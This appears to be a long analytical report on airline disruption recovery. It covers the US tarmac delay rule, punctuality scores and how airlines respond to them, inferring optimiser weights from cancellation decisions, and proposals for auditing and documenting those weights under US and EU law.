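| Cancel 20–80% of affected flights | 2.8–2.9 |
| Also cancel a return flight for each affected flight | 5.5 |
| Start rebooking one to three hours later | 2.6–2.8 |
| 50% more seats on every flight | 1.8 |
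| Unlimited seats on every flight | 1.4 |

Cancelling the return flight as well, as airlines normally do, nearly doubles the ratio. The researchers chose the return flights with a simple rule, and a good recovery optimiser might find a less harmful way to get aircraft back into position.

Spare seats reduce the extra delay, but even an unlimited supply wouldn't eliminate it, because passengers still have to wait for the next departure. Yan and colleagues attribute about a third of the extra delay on the cancelled flights to a shortage of seats and the rest to the timetable.

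### A later limit that applies only before 5 pm

The same simulation can compare different versions of the rule.

| Limit | Passengers on cancelled flights | Tarmac time saved | Extra delay per minute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, all day | 831,023 | 77.1 million minutes | 3.8 |
| 3 hours, all day | 156,470 | 19.3 million minutes | 3.0 |
| 3.5 hours, all day | 63,183 | 6.4 million minutes | 2.5 |
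| 3 hours, departures before 5 pm | 85,933 | 10.3 million minutes | 1.0 |
| 3.5 hours, departures before 5 pm | 34,201 | 4.6 million minutes | 0.5 |

Yan and colleagues recommend a limit of 3.5 hours for flights due to leave before 5 pm. Cancelling an evening flight does more harm because there may be no other flight that day.

The table probably makes the 5 pm cut-off look better than it is. The calculator's maximum delay rises from eight hours to 16 at 5 pm, which makes evening cancellations look worse. When the researchers used an eight-hour maximum all day, cancelling evening flights still added more delay than cancelling earlier ones, but the difference was smaller.

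The proposal would also save less than a quarter of the tarmac time that the three-hour rule saves. The limit would not protect a passenger on a 6 pm flight, however long the wait. A regulator could reduce that risk by extending the evening limit to, say, four hours instead of removing it.

### The change to the deadline

Yan and colleagues also suggested measuring the delay only up to when an aircraft begins to return to the gate. Under the original wording, an airline had to guess how long it would take to reach a gate, and the risk of a large fine encouraged it to turn back too soon. Congress made this change in 2016, and the US Department of Transportation's *Tarmac Delay Rule* (2021) added it to the department's regulations.

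Airlines wanted a decision to return to the gate to be enough. The department refused because the time of that decision is hard to verify and the aircraft might not start back for some time. FlyersRights, a passenger group, wanted the aircraft to be moving towards the gate. The department rejected that too, because a crew can't move the aircraft without clearance from air traffic control.

The new wording lets passengers wait longer. Yan and colleagues estimated that returning to the gate takes about 30 minutes, and proposed making the deadline for starting the return that much earlier to compensate. Congress kept it at three hours, so some passengers may now wait about three and a half hours to get off.

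Long tarmac waits have become much more common again. GAO counted 693 tarmac delays of more than three hours in the 12 months before the rule took effect and 20 in the 12 months after. In 2025 there were 708 on domestic flights, according to a consumer report covered by MyNewsLA. That was 63% more than in 2024, according to Denver7's *Report Denver based Frontier among worst airlines for delays in 2025*.

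The figures aren't fully comparable, because more airlines now have to report and a flight can legally exceed three hours if it has begun to return. Still, the number of long waits is back to roughly what it was before the rule. FlyersRights had already told the department that long waits became more frequent after enforcement changed in 2016. The studies of cancellations described above all use earlier data, so they can't show whether passengers now get fewer cancellations in exchange.

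### Whether an hour on board is worse than an hour in the terminal

Yan and colleagues had no data on how individual passengers value their time, so they measured delay in minutes. To judge whether the rule helps passengers, someone has to decide how much worse it is to wait on board. One simple measure of harm is:

harm = w × time on the tarmac + all other delay

Here w is the number of minutes elsewhere that are as bad as one minute on the tarmac. The rule helps if w is more than about four, rather than three, because total passenger delay already includes the wait on board. If tarmac time falls by one minute and total delay still rises by three, passengers wait four more minutes elsewhere.

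The break-even value is about 2.7 if airlines cancel immediately and about 12 if they wait until the three-hour limit. For the proposed 3.5-hour rule before 5 pm, it is about 1.5. If the simulation is right, even a modest dislike of being stuck on board would justify the proposed rule.

There are good reasons to give time on board a high weight. Passengers can't leave, get medicine from a suitcase or easily make other travel arrangements. A long wait can be dangerous for someone who is ill and miserable for a small child. The EU's Court of Justice took this confinement into account in the Germanwings case.

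However, the alternative to waiting on board is often a cancelled flight, which is much worse than an extra hour in a comfortable terminal. In the simulation, cancellation more than doubled the average delay to over ten hours. Some people would spend the night at the airport or miss the event they were travelling to. The rule's requirements for food, water and toilets make waiting on board less unpleasant without cancelling any flights.

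The value of w probably rises as the wait goes on. In 2007, 83% of the long taxi-outs lasted less than four hours, and only 45 flights waited five hours or more. A rule that prevented those extreme waits would be much easier to justify than one that cancelled a flight after three hours when it was about to take off. Consumer groups told GAO that they strongly supported the rule, but none of these studies asked passengers for their own preferences. A survey could ask them to choose between realistic options, such as another hour on board with a good chance of leaving or a seat the next morning.

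### How the US publishes punctuality

The Tarmac Delay Rule affects very few flights, but the government's punctuality scores cover millions. The US Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026) covers domestic flights by the 14 US airlines that each earn at least 0.5% of domestic passenger revenue, and flights that regional partners operate under the big airlines' brands. The report counts a flight as on time if it reaches the gate less than 15 minutes after its scheduled arrival.

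By this measure, 76.4% of flights were on time in 2025, down from 78.1% in 2024. That was the worst result since 2014, according to CBS News' *Summer air travel could be rough. Here's how travelers can prepare*. Hawaiian Airlines came first with 82.0% and Frontier last with 70.7%. Most airline and travel agency booking systems also display a one-digit score for each flight. An 8, for example, means the flight was on time 80% to 89.9% of the time in the latest month.

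Small differences can change an airline's rank. In 2025 Spirit came fourth with 77.25% of flights arriving on time, and Alaska came fifth with 77.24%. Alaska and its partners scheduled 422,375 flights, so about 40 more on-time arrivals would have closed the published gap. An airline that cares about its rank therefore has a reason to closely watch flights about to miss the cut-off.

The punctuality score gives much less reason to help a flight that has already missed the on-time cutoff. Suppose two flights each carry 100 passengers, and one is expected to be 18 minutes late and the other 70. A spare ground crew can save five minutes on the first flight or 30 on the second.

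| | Help the first flight | Help the second flight |
|---|---|---|
| Final delays | 13 and 70 minutes | 18 and 40 minutes |
| Flights on time | 1 | 0 |
| Passenger delay saved | 500 minutes | 3,000 minutes |

An optimiser that maximised the score would help the first flight, even though helping the second would benefit passengers six times as much. Similarly, in KLM's punctuality experiment, passengers missed connections more often when the program was set to reduce late flights.

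The 15-minute score is also a poor measure of how late the other flights are. Denver7 reports that one flight in 12 arrived more than an hour late in 2025. Those flights made up about a third of all flights that were not on time, but each lowered the score only as much as a flight that was 16 minutes late. Cancelled flights also count as not on time, although the department publishes cancellation rates separately.

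### Whether airlines respond to the cut-off

Airlines reduce delay on some flights that are about to miss the 15-minute target. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe studied flights close to the cut-off and found that differences in how airlines responded were related to their employee bonus schemes.

A published ranking changes people's work only when an airline turns it into an instruction, a bonus or a term in its optimiser's objective function. If staff receive a bonus when the airline reaches a certain rank, they have a reason to hurry a flight that is 16 minutes late and little reason to hurry one that is already an hour late.

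Everyone on board a hurried flight gains if ground staff have its gate ready sooner. But hurrying it does harm when the airline takes those staff, or that gate, away from a flight with more people or more connections at risk. Arrival times alone don't show which happened, so a good study would also need to look at the other flights at the airport.

### Flights that the scores leave out

An airline can also protect its score by moving delays to flights that the score doesn't cover. This was easier in 2010, when only airlines with at least 1% of domestic passenger revenue had to report. GAO found that the official data covered 69% of scheduled flights and left out many regional airlines that served small towns.

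Official data, which omitted some flights, suggested that flights to rural areas were slightly more reliable than flights to large cities. Data from FlightStats, a commercial service that tracked almost all flights, showed the opposite.

| Flights delayed, cancelled or diverted in 2010 | Official data | FlightStats |
|---|---|---|
| To rural communities | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| To large metropolitan areas | 20.2% | 21.6% |

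GAO also found that two large airlines cancelled 1.96% and 1.51% of their own flights, but 2.46% and 2.43% of the flights that regional partners operated for them. Large airlines often decide which of their partners' flights to cancel. This doesn't prove that they were protecting their scores, because cancelling a smaller regional aircraft's flight affects fewer people, and regional aircraft are more likely to face restrictions in bad weather.

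The department has since lowered the reporting threshold to 0.5% and now publishes combined scores for each large airline and its partners. Pushing a delay onto a partner's flight does not improve the combined score. In 2025 American's partners were more punctual than American itself (74.3% against 72.7%), while United's were less punctual than United (75.9% against 77.7%).

### Adding time to the schedule

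The score compares a flight's arrival time with its timetable, so an airline can improve its score by schedule padding, which means scheduling more time than the flight usually needs. Suppose a flight leaves on time on ten days and takes 115, 118, 120, 124, 128, 133, 138, 144, 152 and 165 minutes to reach the gate.

| | Scheduled for 120 minutes | Scheduled for 135 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Flights on time | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
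| Average lateness, counting early arrivals as zero | 14.4 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Average journey time | 133.7 minutes | 133.7 minutes |

The extra 15 minutes raise the punctuality score from 60% to 80%, but nobody arrives any sooner. They also reduce the delay an optimiser counts, because it normally measures lateness against the timetable. If its objective penalises delays of 15 minutes or more, four of the ten flights incur the penalty under the shorter schedule and two under the longer one.

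Padding can still help passengers. A realistic arrival time makes it easier to arrange a lift or a meeting, and leaves fewer people with connections they are likely to miss. It also gives the airline time to absorb small delays before the aircraft's next flight. But passengers have to set aside more time for every trip, and the airline gets less flying from each aircraft. The Berkeley estimate of what US delays cost passengers includes time lost to padding, as GAO notes, so it counts some costs that punctuality scores leave out.

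Congestion may have made the journey slower, so a longer timetable isn't proof of manipulation. Comparing scheduled times with actual journey times on the same route over several years is a better test. If the scheduled time grows while the journey takes as long as before, any improvement in the score comes from the timetable. Departure times provide another check, which Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski used in their study of EU261.

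## Estimating an airline's weights from its decisions

Airlines rarely publish the weights in their objective functions, but outsiders can see many of the resulting decisions. A revealed weight is one inferred from those decisions rather than stated by the airline.

The formal method, inverse optimisation, finds an objective, constraints or both that would make a given set of decisions at least approximately optimal (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, *Inverse Optimization*, 2021). *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026), for example, applies it to expert planners in industry.

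For an airline with known constraints, the task is to find weights that satisfy this condition for every decision:

Σ w(k) × h(k, chosen plan) ≤ Σ w(k) × h(k, other plan), for every other plan available

Here h(k, plan) is the amount of one kind of harm in a plan, such as minutes of delay, and w(k) is its weight. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition without explaining anything, so the analyst fixes one weight, usually at 1, and estimates the others relative to it.

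### Working backwards from held flights

In the earlier example, holding a flight for 40 minutes causes 6,800 minutes of ordinary delay, while leaving without the 20 late passengers delays them by a total of 6,000 minutes. Let a be the weight on a minute of ordinary delay and b the weight on a minute lost by someone who misses a connection, and suppose the airline considers nothing else. The weighted delay is then 6,800a if the flight waits and 6,000b if it leaves. These are equal when b/a is 6,800/6,000, or about 1.13. The airline's b/a must be at least that high if it holds the flight, and no higher if it doesn't.

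One decision gives only an upper or a lower limit. Decisions with different numbers narrow the range, as these invented cases show.

| Flight | Delay from holding | Delay from leaving | Break-even b/a | Decision | Possible b/a so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 people × 40 minutes = 6,800 | 20 people × 300 minutes = 6,000 | 1.13 | Hold | 1.13 or more |
| 2 | 120 × 30 = 3,600 | 10 × 180 = 1,800 | 2.00 | Leave | 1.13 to 2.00 |
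| 3 | 150 × 20 = 3,000 | 8 × 250 = 2,000 | 1.50 | Hold | 1.50 to 2.00 |
| 4 | 180 × 25 = 4,500 | 10 × 250 = 2,500 | 1.80 | Leave | 1.50 to 1.80 |

Judging from four decisions, the airline appears to count a minute lost to a missed connection as much as 1.5 to 1.8 minutes of ordinary delay. Only decisions with a break-even ratio within that range would narrow it. A thousand more flights with a ratio of 0.5 would leave it unchanged if the airline held them all.

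Real decisions are rarely so consistent. Suppose the airline also holds a flight with 100 people for 30 minutes to save five passengers from arriving 240 minutes late. That implies a ratio of at least 2.5, which contradicts two of the earlier decisions. The analyst can look for the ratio that leaves the smallest total error, which here is 1.8. At that ratio, four decisions fit, but holding the fifth flight is worse than leaving by the equivalent of 840 minutes of ordinary delay. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015) reviews such methods and proposes estimating the weights and the true optimal decisions together.

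Economists usually handle inconsistency with a choice model, which predicts how likely each decision is instead of requiring every decision to be optimal. The main studies of airline cancellations use this approach.

### Which flights airlines cancel

In *An Investigation Into the Determinants of Flight Cancellations*, Rupp and Holmes (2005) analysed a random sample of about 1.4 million flights by the major airlines, drawn from US government records of 35 million domestic flights between January 1995 and August 2001. The airlines cancelled 2.56% of the sampled flights. The models allowed for weather, congestion, time of day, labour disputes and differences between airlines.

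Airlines were less likely to cancel full flights, flights on routes they served infrequently and the last flight of the day. The cancellation rate was 28% lower for flights leaving an airline's own hub and 26% lower for flights going to one. It was about 9% higher on routes with only one airline, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the model allowed for differences between airports. Single-airline routes are more common at small airports, which often lack mechanics, so Rupp and Holmes attribute the extra cancellations to the airports rather than to weak competition.

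In *Revealed Preference of Airlines' Behavior under Air Traffic Management Initiatives*, Xiong (2010) studied ground delay programmes, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds flights at their origin because the destination can't accept them all on time, and gives each a later landing slot. An airline can cancel one flight and use its slot to bring another forward. The data cover 624 programmes at eight airports in 2006. These programmes affected 167,584 flights, of which airlines cancelled 5,584.

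Xiong's main model has this form:

chance of cancellation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−V))

V is a weighted sum of the flight's features. Each minute of delay the FAA assigned to a flight added 0.01 to V, so another 90 minutes multiplied the odds of cancellation by about 2.5. Airlines were 1.4 times as likely to cancel a 40-seat flight as a 110-seat one. In a version of the model where the effect of delay could vary with its length, delays under 15 minutes had no significant effect. Xiong suggests this is because such flights still count as on time.

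The two studies agree about how full and how frequent flights are, but differ on several other features.

| Feature of the flight | Rupp and Holmes | Xiong |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller | Less likely to be cancelled | Less likely |
| More flights on the same route | More likely | More likely |
| Larger aircraft | No clear link | Less likely |
| Higher revenue or fare | Less likely in most models | Slightly more likely |
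| Going to the airline's hub | Less likely | More likely |
| Longer distance | No clear link in most models | Less likely |
| Only one airline on the route | No clear link after allowing for airports | Not included |

Xiong's result on aircraft size is more convincing than Rupp and Holmes's. Rupp and Holmes left out regional airlines, which fly most of the small aircraft, and could match only about half of their flights to an aircraft register. The difference in the results on hubs may be real, because Xiong studied only congested days. Gates at a congested hub are scarce, and a passenger stranded at home may be better off than one stranded halfway. Cancelling a flight to the hub can therefore make sense on a congested day, even if the airline normally avoids cancelling such flights.

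The results on money are weak in both studies. In Rupp and Holmes's work, the link with revenue usually disappeared when they used a different measure of how full the flights were. When Xiong modelled airlines separately, higher fares made one airline more likely to cancel and another less likely. The results on distance are no more reliable. Xiong found that airlines preferred to cancel short flights, perhaps because they can wait longer before deciding and the weather may improve. But *Modelling airline flight cancellation decisions* (Xiong and Hansen, 2013) reports that airlines are less likely to cancel shorter flights.

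Xiong's model also helps to interpret GAO's finding that large airlines cancelled a higher share of their regional partners' flights than of their own. After allowing for aircraft size, distance and other features, Xiong found that airlines were slightly more likely to cancel their own flights than their partners'. Regional flights may be cancelled more often because they use small aircraft and cover short distances, rather than because a partner operates them.

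### How many minutes of delay a cancellation is worth

Xiong also examined 2,542 requests in which an airline asked the FAA to rearrange its landing slots, typically by offering to cancel one flight if others could land earlier. Each request covered two to five flights. Xiong assumed that the airline preferred the arrangement it requested to every other possible arrangement of the same flights and slots.

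To test that, Xiong had to reconstruct the alternatives. Three flights and three slots allow up to 33 arrangements if at least one flight operates, and five of each allow up to 1,545. Xiong removed any arrangement that gave a flight a landing slot earlier than it could have reached the airport. This left six or fewer options in 57% of the requests.

The results imply that an airline would cancel an average flight to save its other flights about 106 minutes of delay. A simpler model, which treated similar arrangements as unrelated, gave 148 minutes from the same data, so the choice of model alone raised the estimate by about 40%.

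Both figures are below the 250 minutes of flight delay implied by the published weights discussed earlier. Xiong's figures leave out the delay to the cancelled flight itself, which the airline also avoids. If that flight would have been 100 minutes late, the airline would have avoided 206 minutes in total. Xiong's sample may also understate the weight airlines give to cancellations, because airlines send these requests only when they see a trade worth making.

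### The flight cuts of November 2025

In November 2025, while air traffic controllers were working without pay during a US government shutdown, the FAA ordered airlines to cut domestic flights at 40 busy airports. The cuts began at 4% on 7 November and were due to reach 10% a week later, according to *FAA Issues Emergency Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports* (2025), an alert from the airport executives' association AAAE. Airlines had to cut the same percentage of flights but could largely choose which ones, so their choices are evidence of which flights they valued least.

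On the first day, airlines had cancelled 748 of 25,375 flights in advance, according to figures from Cirium, an aviation data company, cited in the View from the Wing blog post *I'm Writing From an American Airlines Flight I Thought Would Cancel*. Most of the cuts were to short regional flights and routes with several flights a day. United, for example, cancelled four of its 12 flights from Colorado Springs to Denver, about 70 miles away. McLaughlin (2025) found in *How are Airlines Complying With the FAA's Flight Reduction Mandate* that nearly all the flights on United's published list for 7–9 November were shorter than 500 miles.

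United had said it would cut regional flights and other domestic flights that didn't link two of its hubs, according to Claims Journal's *US Airlines Cut Flights, With More Cancellations into Next Week* (2025). Its decisions matched that policy, as none of the United flights on the Cirium list ran between two of its hubs.

These choices are hard to turn into weights. Cancelling a small aircraft's flight on a busy route inconveniences few people and loses little revenue, so an airline that cared only about passengers would often choose the same flight as one that cared only about money. The same problem affects Rupp and Holmes's conclusion that airlines try to limit inconvenience, since full flights also earn more. The two motives would be easier to separate if an airline had to cancel either a full flight of people on cheap tickets or a half-empty one that earned more.

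The order also barred each operating company within an airline's brand from cutting more than 15% of its flights, and it let the FAA reject cuts that fell too heavily on particular communities or times of day. McLaughlin found that United spread its cancellations across the day, but United may have done so only to comply with the order.

Some cancellations did not reflect an airline's choice about which flights to cut. Airlines for America's *News Updates* (2025) attributes only 60% of its members' staffing-related cancellations on 7–9 November to the order. *The World's Most Magical Airport on Earth* (2025), a University of Chicago study of Orlando's airport, concludes that disruption on routes to and from Newark came from strain on air traffic control rather than individual airlines' behaviour. The evidence also covers only ten days, because the FAA (2025) ended the order on 17 November.

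### Why revealed weights can be wrong

An airline's decisions alone reveal only the ratios between its weights, because doubling every weight would leave every decision the same. The four decisions in the first table, for example, fit weights of 1 and 1.6 as well as they fit 100 and 160. To express a weight in money, an analyst needs a decision that involves a known cost. If an airline spends €2,000 on extra fuel solely to save passengers 400 minutes of delay, it values each minute at €5 or more.

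The estimated weights also reflect any cost the analyst leaves out. In the holding example, an airline that minimised only its own costs would also hold the flight if it had to pay compensation. An analyst who ignored compensation would conclude that the airline cared about missed connections, when it might care only about the payments and could decide differently as soon as compensation law changed.

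Hidden constraints can also look like preferences. Suppose the airline refused to hold flight 4 in the table because the crew would have run out of legal working hours. Holding was impossible, so the refusal gives no information about the weights, and the range widens to between 1.5 and 2.0. Rupp and Holmes describe similar problems in real data. Hubs have more mechanics, spare parts and replacement crews, which could explain their lower cancellation rates. Airlines also do more routine maintenance in the middle of the week, leaving more spare aircraft for weekends, which could help explain why Sunday flights were about 21% less likely to be cancelled than Wednesday flights.

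Xiong couldn't observe crew and aircraft assignments, and treated their effect as random. That works only if the assignments are unrelated to the features in the model. If small aircraft had fewer reserve crews, for instance, the crew shortage would show up in the estimates as a low weight on their passengers.

Controllers' changes make it harder to study the software. At SWISS, controllers still plan most schedule changes themselves, so weights estimated from the airline's flight records would mostly reflect their judgement and be a poor guide to OPSD's objective function. Those weights would still matter to passengers, who are affected by the final decision.

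Even if nobody changed the software's plan, it may not have been the best plan under the software's own weights. In the KLM study, the exact solver cancelled far more flights than local search did, although both used the same costs. An outsider who assumed that each had found the lowest-cost plan would wrongly conclude that local search used a much higher cost for cancellations.

### Data that would improve the estimates

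The most useful addition would be the option set, meaning every plan that was feasible when the airline made its decision. An airline could supply the information needed to reconstruct it, including the spare aircraft, the crews' remaining hours and the delays it expected. Analysts could then exclude alternatives that were never possible. They should not use information that arrived later, because a decision that looks careless in hindsight may have been sensible at the time.

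Booking records would show how many people each decision affected. Rupp and Holmes had only monthly averages for how full flights were and quarterly average fares, so they couldn't tell whether a cancelled flight was nearly empty that day. Booking records would also show which passengers had connections, which analysts must otherwise estimate with tools such as the passenger delay calculator.

Each plan that the software considered and rejected adds another comparison. If the log also records the plans' scores, the analyst may be able to calculate the weights directly. Suppose one plan has 100 minutes of ordinary delay and 50 minutes lost to missed connections, and scores 180. Another has 200 and 20 minutes, and scores 232. If the score is the sum of the two weighted delays, the weight must be 1 for ordinary delay and 1.6 for time lost to missed connections.

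Plans that controllers rejected show where their judgement differs from the software's output. A controller might reject a plan because it treats passengers badly, or because a gate has just closed and the software's data doesn't include the closure. If controllers briefly noted their reasons, analysts could tell these cases apart.

### Replaying disruptions through the software

A replay test gets around many of these problems by running the software on a fixed set of disruptions and changing one detail at a time. It has five steps:

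1. Save the flights, aircraft, crews, bookings and forecasts as they stood when the airline had to act.
2. Fix the software version, its weights and its time limit.
3. Run each case and save the plan before a controller changes it.
4. Change one detail, such as the number of late passengers, and run the case again.
5. Find the point at which the software switches plans, and calculate the ratio of weights that it implies.

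In the holding example, the tester could vary the number of late passengers while keeping 150 people on board. If n people are late, holding costs 40 × (150 + n) × a and leaving costs 300 × n × b. If the software sends the flight without the late passengers when there are 13 of them but holds it when there are 14, the ratio b/a must lie between 1.56 and 1.67. This range is narrower than the one from the four past decisions because the tester can choose cases close to the switching point.

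The tester can check for a hidden constraint by relaxing it. If the software does not hold a flight at first but holds it once the crew has two more legal hours, the duty limit explains the first decision. The tester can also check whether frequent flyers get priority by swapping the status of two stranded passengers, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the last seat goes to a different person.

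To check for a weak search, the tester can give the software more time or repeat each run with different random choices. This is practical if the software is fast. KLM's program took less than 30 seconds on average, so running 1,000 disruptions 50 times each would take at most about 417 hours on one machine, or just over eight on 50 machines.

The KLM researchers did something similar when they ran the same disruptions under two different objectives, but they already knew the weights and wanted to see how the plans changed. A replay test uses changes in the plans to work out the weights.

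The test requires access to the software, and the results apply only to the version and settings tested, so an airline that changed its weights would need a new test. A test that used only short delays could miss how the software treats passengers during a snowstorm, when the airline must cancel many flights and seats are scarce.

A replay measures what the software proposes, which may differ from what the airline does. Suppose the software would hold the flight for 14 late passengers, but controllers overrule it unless there are at least 20. The software's ratio is about 1.6, but the ratio behind the airline's final decisions is between 1.13 and 1.19. To find that difference, the tester needs the controllers' decisions as well as the software's plans.

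## What designers and regulators can disclose and audit

A replay test can estimate an optimiser's weights, but only the airline can record who chose them and why. Its designers could add a register of weights, a display of alternative plans, a sensitivity report, a log of overrides and a review whenever a weight changes. SWISS and KLM already have some of these in part.

### A register of weights

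A register lists every price in the objective function with its source, the department responsible and the date it was last set. The invented entries below are the components of the price of making one passenger miss a connection.

| Part of the price | Amount | Source | Owner | Last set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | €75 | €250, with 30% expected to claim | Legal | March 2026 |
| Meals and hotel | €45 | Last year's average bill | Customer service | January 2026 |
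| Goodwill | €60 | Study of repeat bookings | Revenue | June 2023 |
| Controllers' adjustment | €20 | Judgement | Control centre | May 2025 |
| Total | €200 | | | |

OPSD's passenger costs also mix legal penalties, estimated lost revenue and hand calibration. A single figure of €200 would hide both the age of the goodwill estimate and the need to raise the price by €50 if half of passengers started to claim.

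The register should include losses with no price, hard constraints, the order in which the software makes decisions, and the software's time limit, because each affects who bears the losses.

Some weights have no written source because nobody has stated the aim behind them. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) suggests interviewing decision-makers about their aims and how much each matters, drafting an objective from the answers, and refining it with them until the objective reflects their values. Its example is software that predicts people's job prospects, but an airline could do the same with controllers and crews.

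A register doesn't show what effect the weights have. Two search methods with the same prices can cancel very different numbers of flights, as the KLM study found. An airline could also cite a respectable source for a number it chose for another reason.

### Showing controllers several plans

An optimiser normally recommends the plan with the lowest total cost, which hides the trade-offs between groups. A display could show several plans and what each would cost every group, as in this invented example.

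| Plan | Airline's cost | Passengers' lost time | Crew members away overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €20,000 | 900 hours | 6 |
| B | €27,000 | 700 hours | 0 |
| C | €30,000 | 300 hours | 18 |
| D | €31,000 | 350 hours | 18 |

Plan C dominates Plan D: it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, so the display can leave D out. No plan dominates any of the other three, so switching between them always makes at least one group worse off. Moving from A to C saves passengers 600 hours at a cost of about €17 per hour saved, but keeps 12 more crew members away from home.

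Changing the weights won't always find every non-dominated plan. Suppose the optimiser minimises the airline's cost plus a price for passengers' time, and ignores crews. It selects A if an hour is priced below €16.67 and C if it is priced higher. It never selects B, because B beats A only above €35 an hour and C only below €7.50. To find B, the software could search for the cheapest plan for the airline that takes no more than 750 hours of passengers' time, then repeat the search with other caps.

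The display can show only plans that the search has found. Group totals also don't show how unevenly losses fall on individuals, so adding the longest individual delay would help.

According to Davies and colleagues, OPSD gave controllers their first full view of each flight's operating costs, which corresponds to part of the first column. KLM's program comes closer to producing a choice of plans, because it runs several searches in parallel and de Bruin and colleagues average the five best results. But all five minimise the same total cost, so they may not offer a real choice between favouring passengers and favouring crews.

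### Finding the weights that matter

A sensitivity report shows how far each weight would have to change for the software to select a different plan. Suppose the airline in the example values passengers' time at €5 an hour and crew members' nights away at nothing, and the software selects Plan A.

| Weight | Current value | Plan changes above | New plan | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of passengers' time | €5 | €16.67 | C | 600 fewer hours lost, 12 more crew members away |
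| A crew member's night away | €0 | €1,000 | B | 200 fewer hours lost, 6 fewer crew members away |

The report can resolve some arguments about values. If one manager wants to price passengers' time at €20 an hour and another at €25, they don't need to settle the difference in this case, because both prices lead to Plan C. The report also shows that a token crew cost of €50 a night would not change the result.

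A single disruption is weak evidence, so an airline should run the report on hundreds of saved cases and repeat each run, as in a replay test, to rule out chance. Testing weights one at a time can miss combinations that matter, and the report can't determine which value is right.

### Recording overrides and reviewing changes

OPSD can already distinguish changes controllers made by hand from those its solvers suggested, and it calculates the figures daily. Davies and colleagues report that the solvers' changes affected 24.7% of SWISS's flights. These counts don't show why controllers accepted one plan and altered another.

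A fuller log would record the software's plan, the final plan, each group's losses under both, and the controller's short reason for the difference. If controllers repeatedly hold flights the software would send, and missing data doesn't explain it, the software may be giving too little weight to missed connections.

Busy controllers may pick the first reason on the list, and accepting a plan doesn't mean they have checked it. In *It Was a Magical Box* (2025), a study of people who work with optimisation software, practitioners warned against trusting polished results that rest on flawed assumptions. Controllers may also avoid overriding the software if managers use the log to judge them, so the airline should agree limits on that use beforehand.

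Before a new weight goes live, the airline can rerun a fixed set of past disruptions with the old and new values and compare each group's losses. A manager outside the team that proposed the change could then approve or reject it. The same review makes sense after a change to the search method or time limit, since either can alter the plans even if the weights stay the same.

Weights also need an expiry date because the conditions they were based on can change. New compensation rules in October 2027, for example, could immediately make an old claim rate wrong. Even a careful review can miss effects that appear only in disruptions unlike the saved ones.

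### Documentation proposals and their evidence

AI developers already have templates for this kind of record, such as model cards for trained models and datasheets for datasets. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a third document, the Reward Report, which would explain what a system optimises and what its designers assume.

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a template. It covers basic details, the system's purpose, its effects on institutions and people, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. Several of its questions suit an airline:

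- How did the designers scale several terms into one objective?
- Which outcomes do they monitor but leave out of the objective, and why?
- Can the people affected contest a decision?
- Which events will trigger a new review?

A changelog records each update and the reason for it, which a one-off description can't do.

The template is for systems that learn from data or that designers regularly update with new data. Gilbert and colleagues note that optimisers for tasks such as school bus scheduling often don't use data this way, but could come to rely on predictions. Airline objectives already include estimates of future claims and lost bookings, so much of the template fits them. An airline would need to add its hard constraints and solver settings, which *It Was a Magical Box* recommends recording in a reusable form.

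There is little evidence that such documents work. Gilbert and colleagues filled in Reward Reports for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, but not for an airline. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 documentation frameworks and 22 papers with empirical findings. They classify the evidence for Reward Reports as a feasibility analysis, meaning that people had completed the template but had not tested it with practitioners.

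Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation of any kind improves governance. In one study they describe, practitioners who had documentation about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. But practitioners struggled to turn their concerns into concrete plans whether or not they had documentation. The review also found that many organisations give staff too little time or reward for writing documentation. An airline's register could easily go out of date for the same reason, unless the software loaded only weights with complete entries.

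### What authorities can demand now

No law discussed here requires an airline to publish its weights, but several existing powers could help an authority or a passenger learn about them.

Section 41712 of title 49 of the US Code lets the Department of Transportation investigate and stop unfair or deceptive practices by airlines. Sections 41708 and 41709 let the department require special reports and inspect airlines' records. An airline that keeps a register or an override log would therefore have trouble refusing to show it to the department.

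Forbidding a particular weighting would be harder. Under a rule the department adopted in 2020, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An airline could argue that making some passengers wait allowed many more to travel. Deception would be easier to prove if, for example, an airline promised to rebook families first while its software put frequent flyers ahead of them.

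EU261 requires each member state to appoint a body to enforce passengers' rights. These bodies can check whether an airline provided care and compensation, but the regulation doesn't set weights that an optimiser must use. Their best reason to examine an optimiser is that its ranking could breach the duty to give priority to people with reduced mobility.

Regulation (EU) 2017/2394, on cooperation between consumer authorities, provides stronger tools. When authorities suspect cross-border breaches of consumer laws, including EU261, they can demand relevant documents and data in any format, inspect premises and make test purchases. They can't use these powers simply to find out whether an airline's priorities are fair, because they must first suspect a breach.

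Passengers' claims can also uncover evidence. An airline that relies on extraordinary circumstances must prove that it took all reasonable measures. A saved list of rejected plans could show that it had no better option, or that it turned down an affordable one. Because the list could hurt their defence, airlines have a reason not to keep one unless the law requires it.

### Personal data and consultation with workers

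The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies when an optimiser uses information about individual passengers or crew members. Article 58 lets data protection authorities order a company to provide information and submit to an audit. These powers could cover how OPSD prices each reservation, but probably not a general price for cancelling a flight.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, they can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

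In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This could weaken an airline's argument that a controller makes the final decision, because a controller who approves hundreds of rebookings with one click may be relying on the software just as heavily. It is less clear whether a later seat is a serious enough loss for the rules on automated decisions to apply. An unexpected night at an airport is a stronger case than an extra hour's wait.

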